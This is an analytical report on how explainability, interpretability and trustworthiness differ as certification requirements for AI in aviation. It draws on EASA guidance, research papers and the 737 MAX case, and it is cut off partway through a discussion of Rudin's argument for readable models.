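# Explainability, interpretability and trustworthiness as separate requirements for safety-critical AI in aerospace

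## What explainable, interpretable and trustworthy mean in aviation

Regulators, engineers and researchers want artificial intelligence (AI) in aircraft, air traffic control and spacecraft operations to be explainable, interpretable and trustworthy. Explainability concerns the information a person gets about how a system reached its result. Interpretability concerns whether a person can follow the model inside the system. Trustworthiness concerns whether the system deserves to be relied on. The literature often conflates the three, and authors sometimes mean different things by the same word. Each property needs its own test, and a system can pass one and fail the others.

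### Learned models and traced code

Most of the debate is about machine learning. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer sets from examples; no programmer writes the rule. For a runway detector, the examples would be images, each with a label marking the runway. During training, an algorithm measures the error between the model's output and the label, then adjusts the parameters to reduce it. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the French-Canadian research programme DEEL, describes this as a search: given pairs (xᵢ, uᵢ) of inputs and correct decisions, the algorithm looks for parameters θ that bring the function h_θ as close as possible to the true relation between inputs and decisions. The paper covers only models that stop learning before the system enters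 service, which seems a sensible place for certification to start.

Some learned models are easy to read, such as a small decision tree or a linear model with fewer than ten variables that each have a plain meaning (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*). A deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic, is much harder to read. *CoDANN II* illustrates this with AlexNet, an image-recognition network in which a single middle layer has 384 filters with 3 × 3 × 256 weights each. No engineer can look up what any of that layer's 884,736 weights stands for.

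Anyone who has the file for such a network can trace an output back through every multiplication, but the trace would run to millions of steps and wouldn't help the reader understand the result. Engineers call a neural network a black box for this reason. Whether the term applies depends on who is using the model. The survey by Guidotti and colleagues on which Cima and colleagues draw reserves it for models too complex to have a transparent explanation of the whole model for specific users.

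Developers of airborne software start from what the aircraft must do, turn that into requirements for each system and then each piece of software, and write code to meet them. The current software standard (DO-178C in the United States, ED-12C in Europe) calls for traceability in both directions, so that every requirement can be traced to code and every line of code to a requirement that justifies it. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau et al., 2021) describes how learned parameters break this traceability, because no requirement corresponds to an individual weight. Developers also cannot write a requirement for "runway" that covers every kind of light, weather and sensor bias, so they gather very large numbers of images and hope the data will cover what the specification leaves out.

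According to the same survey, classical avionics software never needed explainability as a separate topic, because requirements and traceability already let engineers account for each line of code. On this view, explainability came into aviation to make up for the loss of that traceability, and it served engineers and authorities first and pilots only later.

### Regulators, assurance levels and AI levels

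The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) develops common safety rules for the EU and monitors how member states apply them, while national authorities keep many operational tasks, such as licensing pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is EASA's counterpart in the United States. The two agencies follow similar processes for certifying equipment on large aeroplanes, and both expect more rigour when a failure could do more harm.

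Before settling on a design, engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment, in which they rate how severe the failure of each function would be, from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". The severity, together with any protection that the architecture provides, determines the development assurance level, from E (the least demanding) to A. Air traffic systems have their own scale of software assurance levels. EASA's *Concept Paper*, the agency's guidance for machine-learning applications, limits the levels allowed on these scales for now. EASA will at first accept components that learned from labelled examples only at level C or below, and components that learned from unlabelled data only at level D. Its stated reason is that several demanding objectives do not yet have an accepted way to show compliance at the top levels. EASA intends to revisit the limits as experience accumulates.

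EASA uses a separate set of levels to classify AI-based systems by how authority is divided between the system and the end user, the person who works with it in operation. Authority here means the ability to make decisions without approval from anyone else involved.

| AI level | What the system does | End user's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Supports the gathering or analysis of information | Full | A display that predicts an aircraft's climb rate for a controller |
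| 1B, human assistance | Supports a choice between options | Full | A suggested radio frequency that the pilot accepts or amends |
| 2A, cooperation | Implements decisions and actions under the person's direction | Full | Automatic configuration of the aircraft for the approach |
| 2B, collaboration | Takes some decisions and actions itself, under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
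| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts; the person can override it when an alert calls for it | Limited | A fleet of drones whose operator ends one drone's flight after an alert |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no person involved | None | A delivery drone that nobody monitors |

The examples for levels 1B to 3A come from EASA, while those for 1A and 3B only illustrate the definitions. A system's level is the highest that its full capability reaches, even if the crew uses less of that capability on a given flight. If the level is in doubt, the applicant assumes the higher one.

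A system with a low AI level can still pose a high risk. The AI level is based on how authority is divided between the human and the AI, while the assurance level is based on how bad a failure would be. An assistant that only makes suggestions is at level 1B, but if crews act on its suggestions in an emergency, a wrong one could contribute to a very serious failure. EASA uses both scales to decide which of its objectives apply to a system.

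### What counts as explainability

EASA defines AI explainability as a system's capability to provide people with understandable, reliable and relevant information on how it produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. An explanation is one instance of such information. Information can meet some of these criteria and fail others. For example, a list of neuron activations may be reliable but mean nothing to a pilot, and a clear explanation is no use to the crew if it arrives after the aircraft has landed.

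EASA divides explainability into two kinds because the right detail and timing depend on the recipient. *Operational explainability* serves the end user during the task. *Development and post-operational explainability* serves the people who build, certify, maintain or investigate the system and want to see in great detail how it works internally. A maintenance engineer may need either kind. An engineer who uses an image-recognition tool to look for damage in a part is an end user of that tool and needs operational explainability, but going through a flight system's records to find out what it did calls for the post-operational kind.

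Explanations also differ in whether they cover the whole system or a single output, a distinction that Cima and colleagues treat as basic. For a system that detects other aircraft from camera images, an explanation of the whole system describes how it turns images into detections in general, while an explanation of one output describes why the display has just shown traffic ahead. Designers, regulators and investigators can use both kinds, but pilots in flight can use only explanations of single outputs.

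At one point the paper uses "explanation" too broadly. It argues that a documented training process, well-chosen data and the mathematics of generalisation (the theory of how a model performs on inputs it has not met) together explain the whole network, and that this explanation is stronger than any that exists for complex human decisions. This material may well be good evidence that the network performs. But, as the paper grants, an expert who has gone through all of it still cannot say how the weights lead to a decision. The material supports trustworthiness, and calling it an explanation hides that a regulator could have all of it and still have no account of any particular output.

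The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) instead sets out four principles for explainable systems. As Vidot and colleagues summarise them, the system should give evidence or a reason for every output; the explanation should be meaningful to its audience; it should represent how the algorithm actually produced the output; and the system should recognise the limits of its domain and offer no explanation for inputs it was not designed to handle. The third principle is stricter than anything explicit in EASA's wording, which covers the same point only with the word "reliable".

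EASA's more recent language is looser. In a 2026 account of its approach, EASA groups transparency with explainability and asks for the information people need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, at a level that fits the safety and operational context. A good user manual could supply much of that. The older definition is more useful for separating the three properties because it requires information about *how* the application produces its results.

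### Two meanings of interpretability

Sources agree much less on interpretability. EASA writes of making a model "interpretable for the users" but does not define the word in its long annex of definitions. ISO/IEC TS 6254, the international standards bodies' specification on the subject, includes both explainability and interpretability in its title. The comparison also includes three other usages. *A Framework for Trusted Artificial Intelligence in High-Consequence Environments* (Slingerland and Perry, 2021) was written for The Aerospace Corporation and takes many of its examples from space. *The Role of XAI in Transforming Aeronautics and Aerospace Systems* (Cantero, Galafate and colleagues, 2024) reviews explainable AI (XAI) across the sector. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose work is not specific to aviation, has argued since 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models that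 people can understand to begin with.

| Source | Explainability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| EASA | Capability to give people understandable, reliable, relevant and timely information on how results arise | Used in passing, without a definition |
| NIST, as summarised by Vidot and colleagues | A reason for each output, meaningful to its audience, true to the process, within known limits | Not one of the four principles |
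| Delseny and colleagues (DEEL) | Information that completes a person's mental model of the system | Whether a person can connect the information with a mental model they already have |
| Cima and colleagues | An account of the system or of an output, for a given recipient | Not separated from explainability |
| Slingerland and Perry | No separate attribute | How well a user understands, and agrees with, the features to which an output is attributed |
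| Cantero and colleagues | How far a system can clarify the cause of its decisions | Ability to express meaning in terms a person understands; "transparency" is their word for how far a model can be understood by itself |
| Rudin | An account added to a model that people cannot follow | A model whose own form lets people follow it |

In the right-hand column, some authors treat interpretability as a property of information shown to a person, while others treat it as a property of the model.

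The white paper by Delseny and colleagues gives the clearest version of the information-centred view. A series of pictures of a falling ball is interpretable because viewers recognise the path from what they already know about falling objects. The paper pairs interpretability with completeness, which covers how much detail a person needs for a given goal and the conditions in which the explanation holds. Predicting where the ball will land, for example, does not require general relativity. For certification, the two questions are whether the operator can relate the information to their own domain knowledge, and whether it contains enough detail for what they must do in the time available.

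Those questions are useful for assessing a cockpit display, but they do not assess the model itself. A network with millions of weights passes if its outputs come with a picture that pilots find familiar, while a ten-line decision tree fails if its variables are engineering codes that pilots do not know. Under Rudin's usage, the network fails regardless of the picture, and the tree probably passes because an engineer can read all of it.

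The word "agree" is another difficulty in Slingerland and Perry's definition. Their example is an image classifier with masks that highlight the parts of a picture behind each predicted class. A user who sees the submarine highlighted and the prediction "submarine" will agree with it. That agreement depends on what the user believes as much as on what the model did. A model would therefore score badly for using a valid cue unknown to its users, and well for confirming their expectations.

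From here on, *interpretability* means the degree to which a person can follow how the model itself turns inputs into outputs. This is close to Rudin's sense and to what Cantero and colleagues call transparency. Interpretability in the DEEL sense then falls under explainability, where EASA's "understandable" already covers it. This distinction is practical because the two properties need different tests. Testing whether information is understandable involves showing it to pilots or controllers and finding out how they understand it, while testing whether a model is readable involves giving it to engineers and asking them to work out what it will do. If a single word covered both, an applicant could respond to a demand for a readable model by improving the display.

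Cima and colleagues choose not to separate the two words because definitions vary so much between groups and authors. That is defensible in a survey of methods but a poor basis for a requirement, because an applicant has to know what to show.

Interpretability comes in degrees. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is *simulatable* if a person can follow all of it, *decomposable* if a person can understand its separate parts, and *algorithmically transparent* if a person can understand the procedure that trained it. A small decision tree is all three. A deep network is algorithmically transparent and partly decomposable, since its sequence of operations is clear but its weights are not, and no one can simulate it in their head.

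### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness, as this report uses the word, is a property of a system that evidence shows to merit reliance for a stated use under stated conditions, whereas trust is a person's attitude towards the system. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) also distinguishes the two, and treats trustworthiness as the outcome of an objective assessment against appropriate standards. People can trust a system more or less than it merits. A pilot may trust a poor system because it happened to be right on the last fifty flights, or ignore a good one after a single false alarm. The aim is appropriate reliance, where people accept the system's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

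Other authors define trustworthiness, a property of the system, in terms of people's confidence in it. Slingerland and Perry define trusted AI as "actionable confidence" that an algorithm meets user-defined objectives in a proper and understandable way over the system's lifetime. Cantero and colleagues define trustworthiness as confidence about whether a model will act as intended. But people can gain confidence from a persuasive demonstration. If a requirement covered only users' confidence, a training course might satisfy it without any change to the system.

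Trustworthiness depends on the "stated use under stated conditions" as much as on the evidence. Slingerland and Perry give the example of a satellite-image system whose training pictures contained no clouds. It could be dependable over a cloudless desert and useless over the North Sea in winter. Engineers therefore define an *operational design domain*, the range and distribution of conditions in which the AI component is specified to perform, and a claim of trustworthiness applies only within that domain.

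People can also learn when to rely on a system without being given explanations. Slingerland and Perry describe operators of the Aegis Combat System, a naval weapons system that runs continuously, who compare its outputs with their own decisions and so learn which situations it handles and when a person should take over. Their trust comes to match the system's trustworthiness through experience alone. However, this takes time and works badly for rare events, which are the main concern in aviation.

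A more persistent disagreement is over whether trustworthiness includes explainability, as it does in many published lists. Chance and colleagues report that NIST lists explainability alongside accuracy, reliability, security and several other qualities. Their own scheme has a category called "regulatability", which covers whether a system is explainable, transparent and understandable enough to regulate. Such lists make an opaque system less trustworthy by definition, whatever its record. But whether explanations make flying safer should remain an open question, which a definition cannot settle. On the narrower definition, an explanation counts towards trustworthiness only when it helps to show that the system merits reliance.

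### Explaining an output and justifying it

Explaining an output means saying what caused it, whereas justifying it means saying why it is right to act on it. Vidot and colleagues conflate the two when they include "a pilot who requests justification of the decision" before acting in their list of people who need explanations. An explanation may not contain the justification that pilot asked for.

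Suppose the radio-frequency assistant from level 1B listens to the controller and suggests 124.850. The explanation might be that the speech recogniser picked those digits out of the last transmission. The justification would be that the controller has told this flight to change to 124.850. If the controller was talking to another aircraft, the explanation is still true, but the suggestion is wrong.

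In the opposite case, the model may suggest 124.850 because most flights in its training data changed to that frequency at about this point on the route, and the controller happens to have given the same instruction. The pilot is right to act on the suggestion, but the instruction had nothing to do with why the model produced it. A display that read "suggested because of the controller's instruction" would give the pilot a sound justification for changing frequency but a false explanation of the model's output. This would do no harm on this flight, but the pilot would learn to expect the assistant to follow instructions, and would be misled when the controller chose a different frequency and the model still suggested 124.850.

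What people need to know about an AI system's action depends on their job. An accident investigator needs to know what caused it. A pilot with seconds to decide mostly needs to know whether it is right, and can often check that against the instruments or the chart, or with the controller, without knowing anything about the model. An explanation helps the pilot to the extent that it reveals a cause the pilot can recognise as a bad one, such as a transmission meant for somebody else.

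### How the properties come apart

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that these requirements are separate even in a system without AI. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional flight-control software that moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the measured angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, became too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave false high readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crews lost control. The crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals before the first crash.

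By the definitions above, MCAS was interpretable. Its logic was a modest set of conditions that engineers could read, and it was the kind of software that traceability rules exist for. Reading it did not reveal a coding error, because the code did what its requirements specified. The fault was in a requirement that let MCAS move the stabiliser based on a single sensor. The system had no operational explainability for the crew of the first flight, who did not know that it existed. It was not trustworthy, because one failed sensor could make it counteract the pilots' commands.

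These defects needed different repairs. Telling pilots about MCAS addressed their ignorance of it but did not fix the sensor problem. Boeing had told airlines about the system by the time of the second crash, but the design still relied on a single sensor. Knowing that a function exists also doesn't tell pilots when it is acting or on what data, which requires a clear indication in the cockpit. The later redesign compares both sensors and keeps MCAS from acting when they disagree, which addresses trustworthiness whether or not pilots know about the change.

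In a hypothetical opposite case, a neural network uses radar returns to warn crews of severe turbulence ahead. Its makers define the conditions in which it may operate, test it on 200,000 recorded flights not used in training, and have an independent laboratory repeat the test on new flights. It misses fewer severe encounters than the safety assessment allows. A separate monitor switches it off whenever conditions leave the defined range. No engineer can say which feature of the radar picture triggers a particular warning, and the crew sees only the word "turbulence" and a distance.

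This system has good evidence of trustworthiness for its stated use, very little interpretability, and no explainability for the crew. A fair objection to the strength of the evidence is that it covers only the conditions somebody thought to test, and an engineer who could read the model might spot a weakness that none of the 200,000 flights had exercised. Another objection is that a crew given no reason for the warning may hesitate, or may keep obeying it after the radar has developed a fault that the monitor does not catch. The missing explanation matters here because it affects what the crew does, and an experiment with crews could measure that effect.

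## The case for explanations fitted to the operator's task

Human-factors specialists study how equipment, procedures and training affect the people who work with them. Their case against a system like the turbulence warning, which shows a crew only a word and a distance, starts with the crew's tasks. The pilots decide whether to change course and may need to override the system, and the captain is responsible for the outcome. The pilots can learn from a test on 200,000 recorded flights how often the warning is right, but not whether it is right this time.

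The argument is strongest when the operator and the system have different information. Suppose a flight cannot continue to its destination, and a diversion assistant ranks Bordeaux first among the alternative airports. The crew has just heard another pilot report a thunderstorm there. If the display shows that the ranking uses a weather report from fifty minutes ago, the crew can discount the ranking and go to Toulouse. If it shows only "Bordeaux", they have to guess whether the ranking already accounts for the storm. A more accurate model would make such conflicts rarer but would not help the crew resolve them.

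Operators need the same knowledge to override a system as they do to answer for its actions. Formal authority to reject advice is of little use to someone who cannot tell good advice from bad. A captain who has to justify a diversion afterwards also needs a better reason than the assistant's recommendation.

EASA reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. It expects end users to become less aware of the logic behind decisions as systems take over more of them, which may make the interaction less effective and weaken trust. It lists explanations as one of many influences on trust, along with the user's experience, the system's maturity and the predictability of its decisions. It also notes that an explanation that warns of a malfunction will not make the user trust the system more. A good explanation lowers reliance when the system is wrong, which parts of this literature overlook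 by counting acceptance as success.

### EASA's objectives for explanations in operation

Issue 02 of the *Concept Paper*, which EASA published in 2024, breaks operational explainability into objectives for the applicant, the organisation seeking approval for a system. These objectives are guidance until binding rules exist. EASA (2026) has since consulted on a proposed Issue 03. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is moving towards domain-specific requirements.

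Under objective EXP-10, the applicant first characterises the need for explanation separately for each output that bears on the user's task. The maker of a diversion assistant might find that the ranking of airports needs reasons, while the runway lengths shown beside it do not. The applicant therefore cannot simply claim that the system as a whole is explainable.

EXP-11 calls for explanations in a clear and unambiguous form. EASA adds that users should perceive the explanation correctly, understand it in the context of their task and be better able to carry out the action. EXP-12, the most useful of the set, deals with relevance. An explanation is relevant if the recipient can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. A message that only makes the user feel confident is not relevant, however clear it is.

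The agency lists what a relevant explanation might contain. The diversion assistant shows what each item could mean in practice:

- **The goal** behind the output, such as landing soon or keeping the most fuel in reserve.
- **Historical perspective**, meaning the assumptions and context of the training. The crew might need to know that the model learned only from flights in Europe.
- **The usual way of reasoning**, either as cause and effect or as the steps taken and the weight of each factor.
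- **Contextual elements** that the system selected and analysed in this case, such as the wind at each airport or a passenger's illness.
- **Strategic aspects**, where the system trades operational needs against cost or risk.
- **Sources of the data.** EASA's own example is a crew of two whose weather information can come from different places. Both pilots need to work from the same source, because the values and their reliability may differ.

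Nobody could read all of this in flight, and EASA offers it as a first set of possible contents. The system's training history hardly belongs on a display. Sources and context probably help pilots most in spotting a bad recommendation, because pilots can compare them with what they already know.

Under EXP-13, the applicant sets the *level of abstraction*, EASA's term for how much detail an explanation gives. The choice depends on the task, the urgency of the situation, the user's expertise and the general trust in the system. A novice may need the steps spelled out, while an expert in a hurry needs a phrase. EASA asks for a trade-off because too much detail takes effort to process and too little leaves the user without understanding.

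Trust is the doubtful item in that list. EASA reasons that users who trust a system may accept less detail, while those who distrust it may want more before they accept its decision. This plausibly describes what people ask for, but using it as a design rule would give the least information to users who trust the system too much, who are the most likely to miss an error.

A similar problem affects EXP-14, under which end users should be able to adjust the level of detail if the system allows customisation. The designer can set a default, users can choose a setting in advance, or the system can adapt the level to circumstances within limits fixed by design. A pilot who has turned the detail down after fifty uneventful flights may need it on the next one. A minimum that users cannot switch off, such as the age of the data, would guard against this.

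Under EXP-15, the applicant defines when explanations are given, based on the urgency of the situation, the user's needs and the effect on the operation. If a system can lower the undercarriage, the crew should know before it does so, because the change affects the aircraft's performance and a surprise could startle them. EASA advises giving strategic information with a long-term effect while the system acts, and more of the short-term, tactical information beforehand. Other explanations can wait until after the action. Under EXP-16, the user can also request an explanation, or more detail, when needed.

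Some explanation takes place before the flight. Pilots who learned in training how an assistant works can often infer why it produced a particular result, which EASA calls *latent explainability*. A pilot who knows that the assistant ignores the availability of maintenance staff will understand why it ranked a remote airfield first, without any message on the screen. EASA suggests that users could also learn beforehand how their airline has customised the system.

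This saves attention, but the pilot's inference is a guess about the system, and it can be wrong in the unusual case where the explanation matters most. It also goes out of date when the manufacturer installs a new version of the model. Training works best for stable facts, such as which data the system uses and which it ignores, and less well for the reasons behind a particular output.

### How the need changes with the AI level

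EASA scales the demand for operational explanations to the AI level.

| AI level | Expected change in how the person and system interact | Explanation needed during operation | Human-factors guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | None | No more than existing systems give | Existing rules for interface design |
| 1B | Medium | Enough to support the user's own decision | New design principles for explanations |
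| 2A | Medium | Enough to cooperate, with feedback on what the system has decided or done | Existing rules adapted, plus criteria for teamwork and the allocation of tasks |
| 2B | High | Enough to negotiate and argue towards a common goal | As for 2A |
| 3A | Very high | Enough to judge whether to override | Level 2 guidance, with more to come |
| 3B | Not applicable | None, since there is no end user | Not applicable in operation |

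At level 1A, EASA sees no need for special explanations because the system does not change the user's work. For large aeroplanes, it can cite a certification specification, CS 25.1302, which requires the flight deck to prevent crew errors as far as possible and to help crews manage those that still occur. Air traffic control has no equivalent. EASA acknowledges that the European regulation on air traffic management does not require equipment designers to consider human factors, and refers applicants to existing methods for assessing human performance. Relying on existing rules therefore gives much weaker assurance for a controller's display than for a pilot's.

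The need is harder to meet when the operator is less involved, because they need more context and may have less time to absorb it. A pilot at level 1B has followed the flight throughout and wants a reason for one suggestion. The drone operator at level 3A does not supervise each aircraft continuously and may have to work out from an alert what has happened, what the system will do next and whether to stop it.

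Level 3B requires no operational explainability, even though the system has more authority there than at any other level. Operational explainability supports a person's task, and at this level nobody has one. Engineers and accident investigators still need information after the event, and EASA has a separate objective for recording it. An applicant should be careful about declaring that there is no end user, because a controller keeping other traffic clear of an unsupervised drone may well want to know why it has turned.

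A drone without an end user is no less dangerous to people on the ground, so explanations to operators cannot be the general foundation of safety for AI in aviation. The human-factors case for explanations applies only where a person must use, check or override an output, and its strength depends on whether that person can do so in practice.

### From a user's question to a specification

None of the objectives from EXP-10 to EXP-16 sets a time limit or a pass mark, and the word "relevant" gives an engineer little guidance. *A User-Centered Ontology for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Bernard, Perello-March and two colleagues at Airbus, proposes a vocabulary to fill that gap. They use "ontology" to mean a formal set of statements that defines concepts through their relations to one another.

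They divide an explanation into parts. The *explanandum* is the aspect of the system's output that the user wants explained, and the *explanans* is the set of facts that meets that need. A *discourse relation*, such as cause, purpose or justification, connects the two. In "the airplane turns right to avoid a cloud", the turn is the explanandum, the cloud belongs to the explanans, and the relation is purpose. The relation matters as much as the facts. It would be true to tell a pilot that the aircraft turned right because its designers made it capable of turning right, but this would not explain the turn.

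The designer works out which explanation the user needs by considering what question the user could have asked. A user who asks "Why should I turn right?" needs to know the benefit of the turn, while one who asks "Why right rather than left?" needs the reason for the preference, which may involve quite different facts. Bernard and colleagues draw on research showing that people tend to want contrastive explanations, which say why one thing happened and not another. Their main example is a diversion assistant that offers Bordeaux, Toulouse or Agen. A pilot who asks why Bordeaux ranks above Toulouse learns that it saves fuel. The designer can anticipate this question and put the answer on the screen, so the display never has to conduct a conversation.

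The most practical part of the paper is its advice on wording requirements. Designers often want an explanation to convince the pilot or build trust, but an engineer cannot check software for such intentions. Bernard and colleagues recommend that human-factors specialists translate them into relations between facts. For example, "the display shall build confidence in the ranking" becomes "the display shall state the difference in fuel between the first and second airports", which a tester can verify by looking.

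Bernard and colleagues' scheme measures an explanation's success by whether the operator acknowledges or agrees with the proposal, which is the wrong measure when the proposal is bad. The scheme also asks for an explanans made of true facts, but a true fact can justify an output without having caused it, as in the radio-frequency example. EASA's validity objective, EXP-17, is the place to catch that error, and it needs its own test. The ontology is also unfinished because it does not yet map operators' kinds of need to the kinds of explanation that would meet them.

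*Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch et al., 2023) reviews 48 articles on what people need to know about AI systems. The researchers, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), did the review in preparation for an AI pilot and an AI partner for air traffic controllers. Developers want to know a model's internal operations, such as its parameter weights. End users mainly want to know why the system produced a result, and experts such as controllers want the answer in the terms of their own profession. Common explanation methods serve developers better because they give far more detail than an end user needs.

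In one of the reviewed studies, on autonomous ships, different audiences wanted different information. Engineers and expert users wanted information about the models and training data. Operators and crew wanted to know the vessel's current state, its planned actions, and when a person should intervene. Passengers wanted only confirmation that the ship could detect and avoid other objects. An explainability requirement that doesn't specify an audience could lead a designer to provide any of these kinds of information.

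For air traffic control, Theis and colleagues recommend contrastive explanations at several levels of detail, delivered when the controller is less busy and has no conflict between aircraft to resolve. The evidence is indirect, because the articles they reviewed come from medicine, robotics, criminal investigation and other fields, and they did not test controllers. They say the requirements must be validated and refined for each application.

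The review also reports that information about causes helps people make decisions in unfamiliar situations, but can make people with experience of a domain less confident and their decisions less accurate. This is a concern when designing for pilots and controllers, who are experienced almost by definition. Explanations for them should perhaps focus on the unusual features of a case and leave out what they already know, though only tests with such experts could settle this.

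Acceptance is an unreliable measure of whether an explanation helps the operator. According to the review, people accept a system more readily if they learn that friends or colleagues trust it. A notice that 94 per cent of the airline's captains follow the diversion assistant might therefore raise acceptance considerably, but it would not help the crew judge whether Bordeaux is the right choice today.

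Neither the ontology nor the review specifies how much detail an operator can absorb in a given number of seconds. Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025) worked this out for the control tower at Alicante, Spain, in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*. According to construal level theory, a theory from psychology, people tend to picture distant things abstractly and near things in concrete detail, whether the distance is in time, space or social relation. McDermott and Folds had earlier used the theory to arrange military information in six layers, from a summary that takes about ten seconds to absorb to a full record that takes over an hour.

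The Alicante assistant suggests the order in which arriving and departing aircraft should use the single runway. A learned model estimates how many seconds remain until each arriving aircraft lands. A conventional optimisation algorithm then looks for the order that minimises total runway time, within constraints that the tower's controllers supplied. A separate set of fixed rules generates the explanations. To design them, the team analysed the controllers' tasks, identified the information controllers needed most and sorted it into layers. The team also adapted the reading times and removed unnecessary layers after a session with controllers, leaving four.

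| Layer | Content | When available | Time to absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of expected traffic | Before and during operations | Under 5 seconds |
| 2 | Layer 1, plus the immediate solution for a change of sequence | During operations | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | Layer 2, plus the data that led to the change | During operations | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | Layer 3, plus a log of all changes in the session | After operations | 1 to 5 minutes |

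Controllers can stop at the second layer in heavy traffic and click through to the third when they have time. This turns EXP-13, EXP-15 and EXP-16 into something a software team can build. The times are design limits, and the paper does not report how long controllers took to read each layer. Its early sessions used low-fidelity prototypes, with a realistic trial planned for later.

The psychological theory also seems less important to the design than the title suggests. According to the theory, a controller at the busiest moment would think in concrete detail, because no one is closer to the traffic, yet the design gives that controller the shortest text. The controller's workload is enough to justify the layers without the theory.

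The second layer contains little text. Beside each aircraft, the controller can read when it is expected to use the runway and, after a change, which aircraft has moved ahead of which. The optimisation produces the expected time, so this text mostly restates the result. The controller has to click to see the underlying cause, such as an arriving aircraft that has slowed down. The short text may still satisfy EXP-12, because a controller can compare the predicted time with the traffic and notice if it looks wrong. A busy expert may find a prediction they can check more useful than an explanation of the algorithm.

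### Writing a requirement that a system can fail

"The system shall be explainable" is a poor requirement because no test could show that a system had failed it. A better one names the output and the user, takes its content from the question that the user would ask, and states how quickly and how reliably users must understand the answer. For the diversion assistant it might read as follows, with illustrative numbers:

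> Whenever the assistant ranks diversion airports in cruise, it shall show why the first airport ranks above the second. Along with the ranking, it shall display the factor that most affected their order, the value of that factor at each airport, and the source and time of the data. A pilot who is qualified on the aircraft type and has completed the assistant's training course shall be able to understand this text within 10 seconds. In a simulator test, 60 such pilots who took no part in the design shall each see one sound ranking and one based on outdated data, in random order, while handling normal radio traffic. The display shall go blank after 10 seconds. At least 57 pilots shall name the deciding factor in both cases, at least 57 shall accept the sound ranking, and at least 57 shall question the outdated one.

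The content answers the contrastive question from the Airbus work, and the ten seconds come from the second layer at Alicante. A display that met the requirement could read "Bordeaux before Toulouse: crosswind 12 against 34 knots, airport reports 13:20". A pilot who has since heard by radio that the wind at Toulouse has dropped to 15 knots would have the information to question the ranking.

The test includes a bad ranking because understanding and agreement are easy to confuse. If every ranking were sound, a pilot who accepted whatever appeared on the screen would get full marks. The test also includes a sound ranking to catch pilots who question everything. A questionnaire on whether pilots found the display clear would not detect either habit.

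If 57 of the 60 pilots succeed, the applicant can be 95 per cent confident that more than 87 per cent of comparable pilots would do so, provided that the 60 are a fair sample. Up to about one pilot in eight might still misread the display. That could be acceptable where a second pilot checks the choice and the crew has time to correct it, but not where a mistake leads quickly to serious harm. The pass mark should therefore be higher for more severe failures.

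Showing with 95 per cent confidence that more than 99 per cent of pilots understand the display would require 299 pilots to take a comprehension test and all pass. The most critical aviation equipment must have a failure rate far below 1 per cent, and no affordable comprehension test could demonstrate such a rate. If safety depends on every pilot reading a message correctly, the designer needs to add another layer of protection.

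The simulator trial cannot show that the crosswind determined the ranking, which is a matter of validity, or that pilots decide better with the explanation than without it. These questions need separate tests, and the second requires a comparison group who see only the ranking.

### When there is no time to read

The most serious practical objection to explanations is that they use up attention when a crew has least to spare. A pilot dealing with an engine fire has to fly the aircraft, work through a checklist and talk to the controller. Reading text that explains a recommendation takes attention from all three tasks, and may leave the crew worse off than if they had never seen it.

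Supporters of explanations concede much of this. EASA states that in a time-critical situation the user will neither need nor benefit from a real-time explanation, and that the explanation can come afterwards. The conventional collision-avoidance system on airliners has long worked this way. It instructs pilots to climb or descend without giving reasons, and crews train to respond within about five seconds. They learn the system's logic in the classroom and can find out after landing why it gave a particular instruction.

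In many cases, a time budget can determine whether to show an explanation. The designer subtracts the time needed to decide and act from the time available, and shows an explanation only if the crew can read it in the time that remains. A diversion in cruise usually leaves minutes, so the crew can spend ten seconds reading, but collision avoidance leaves no time for an explanation. When no time remains, the crew has to rely on training and the system's proven performance, and requiring an explanation at that moment would be a mistake.

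Harder cases lie between these extremes, such as a change of runway during a busy approach, when a crew has perhaps thirty seconds and several other tasks. Presenting the explanation in layers of detail helps, but a busy pilot may never open the layer containing the facts that expose an error. It would be better to put the fact that is easiest to check in the top layer and the fuller account of the reasoning in a lower one.

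Demands on attention also add up across systems, which EASA's objectives do not capture well. Under EXP-10, applicants work through one system's outputs in turn, and each explanation might meet a ten-second limit. But a crew that receives six of them during one approach has up to a minute of reading to do. Somebody has to set a limit for the whole flight deck and decide which explanations take priority when the total exceeds it, and the maker of a single assistant is not in a position to do that.

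## The case for models that people can read

Engineers can read a model before it flies, so a readable model does not compete for a busy crew's attention as a cockpit explanation does. It also needs no separate program to explain its outputs. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the main argument for preferring such models to black boxes with added explanations. Its examples come mostly from medicine, criminal justice, electricity supply and finance, so the argument needs checking before it is applied to aircraft.

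### Rudin's premises

Rudin first argues that a separate explanation can be wrong about the model. She uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. A perfect imitation would make the black box unnecessary, so an imitation used alongside it must differ from it somewhere. If the two agree 90 per cent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user can't tell which.

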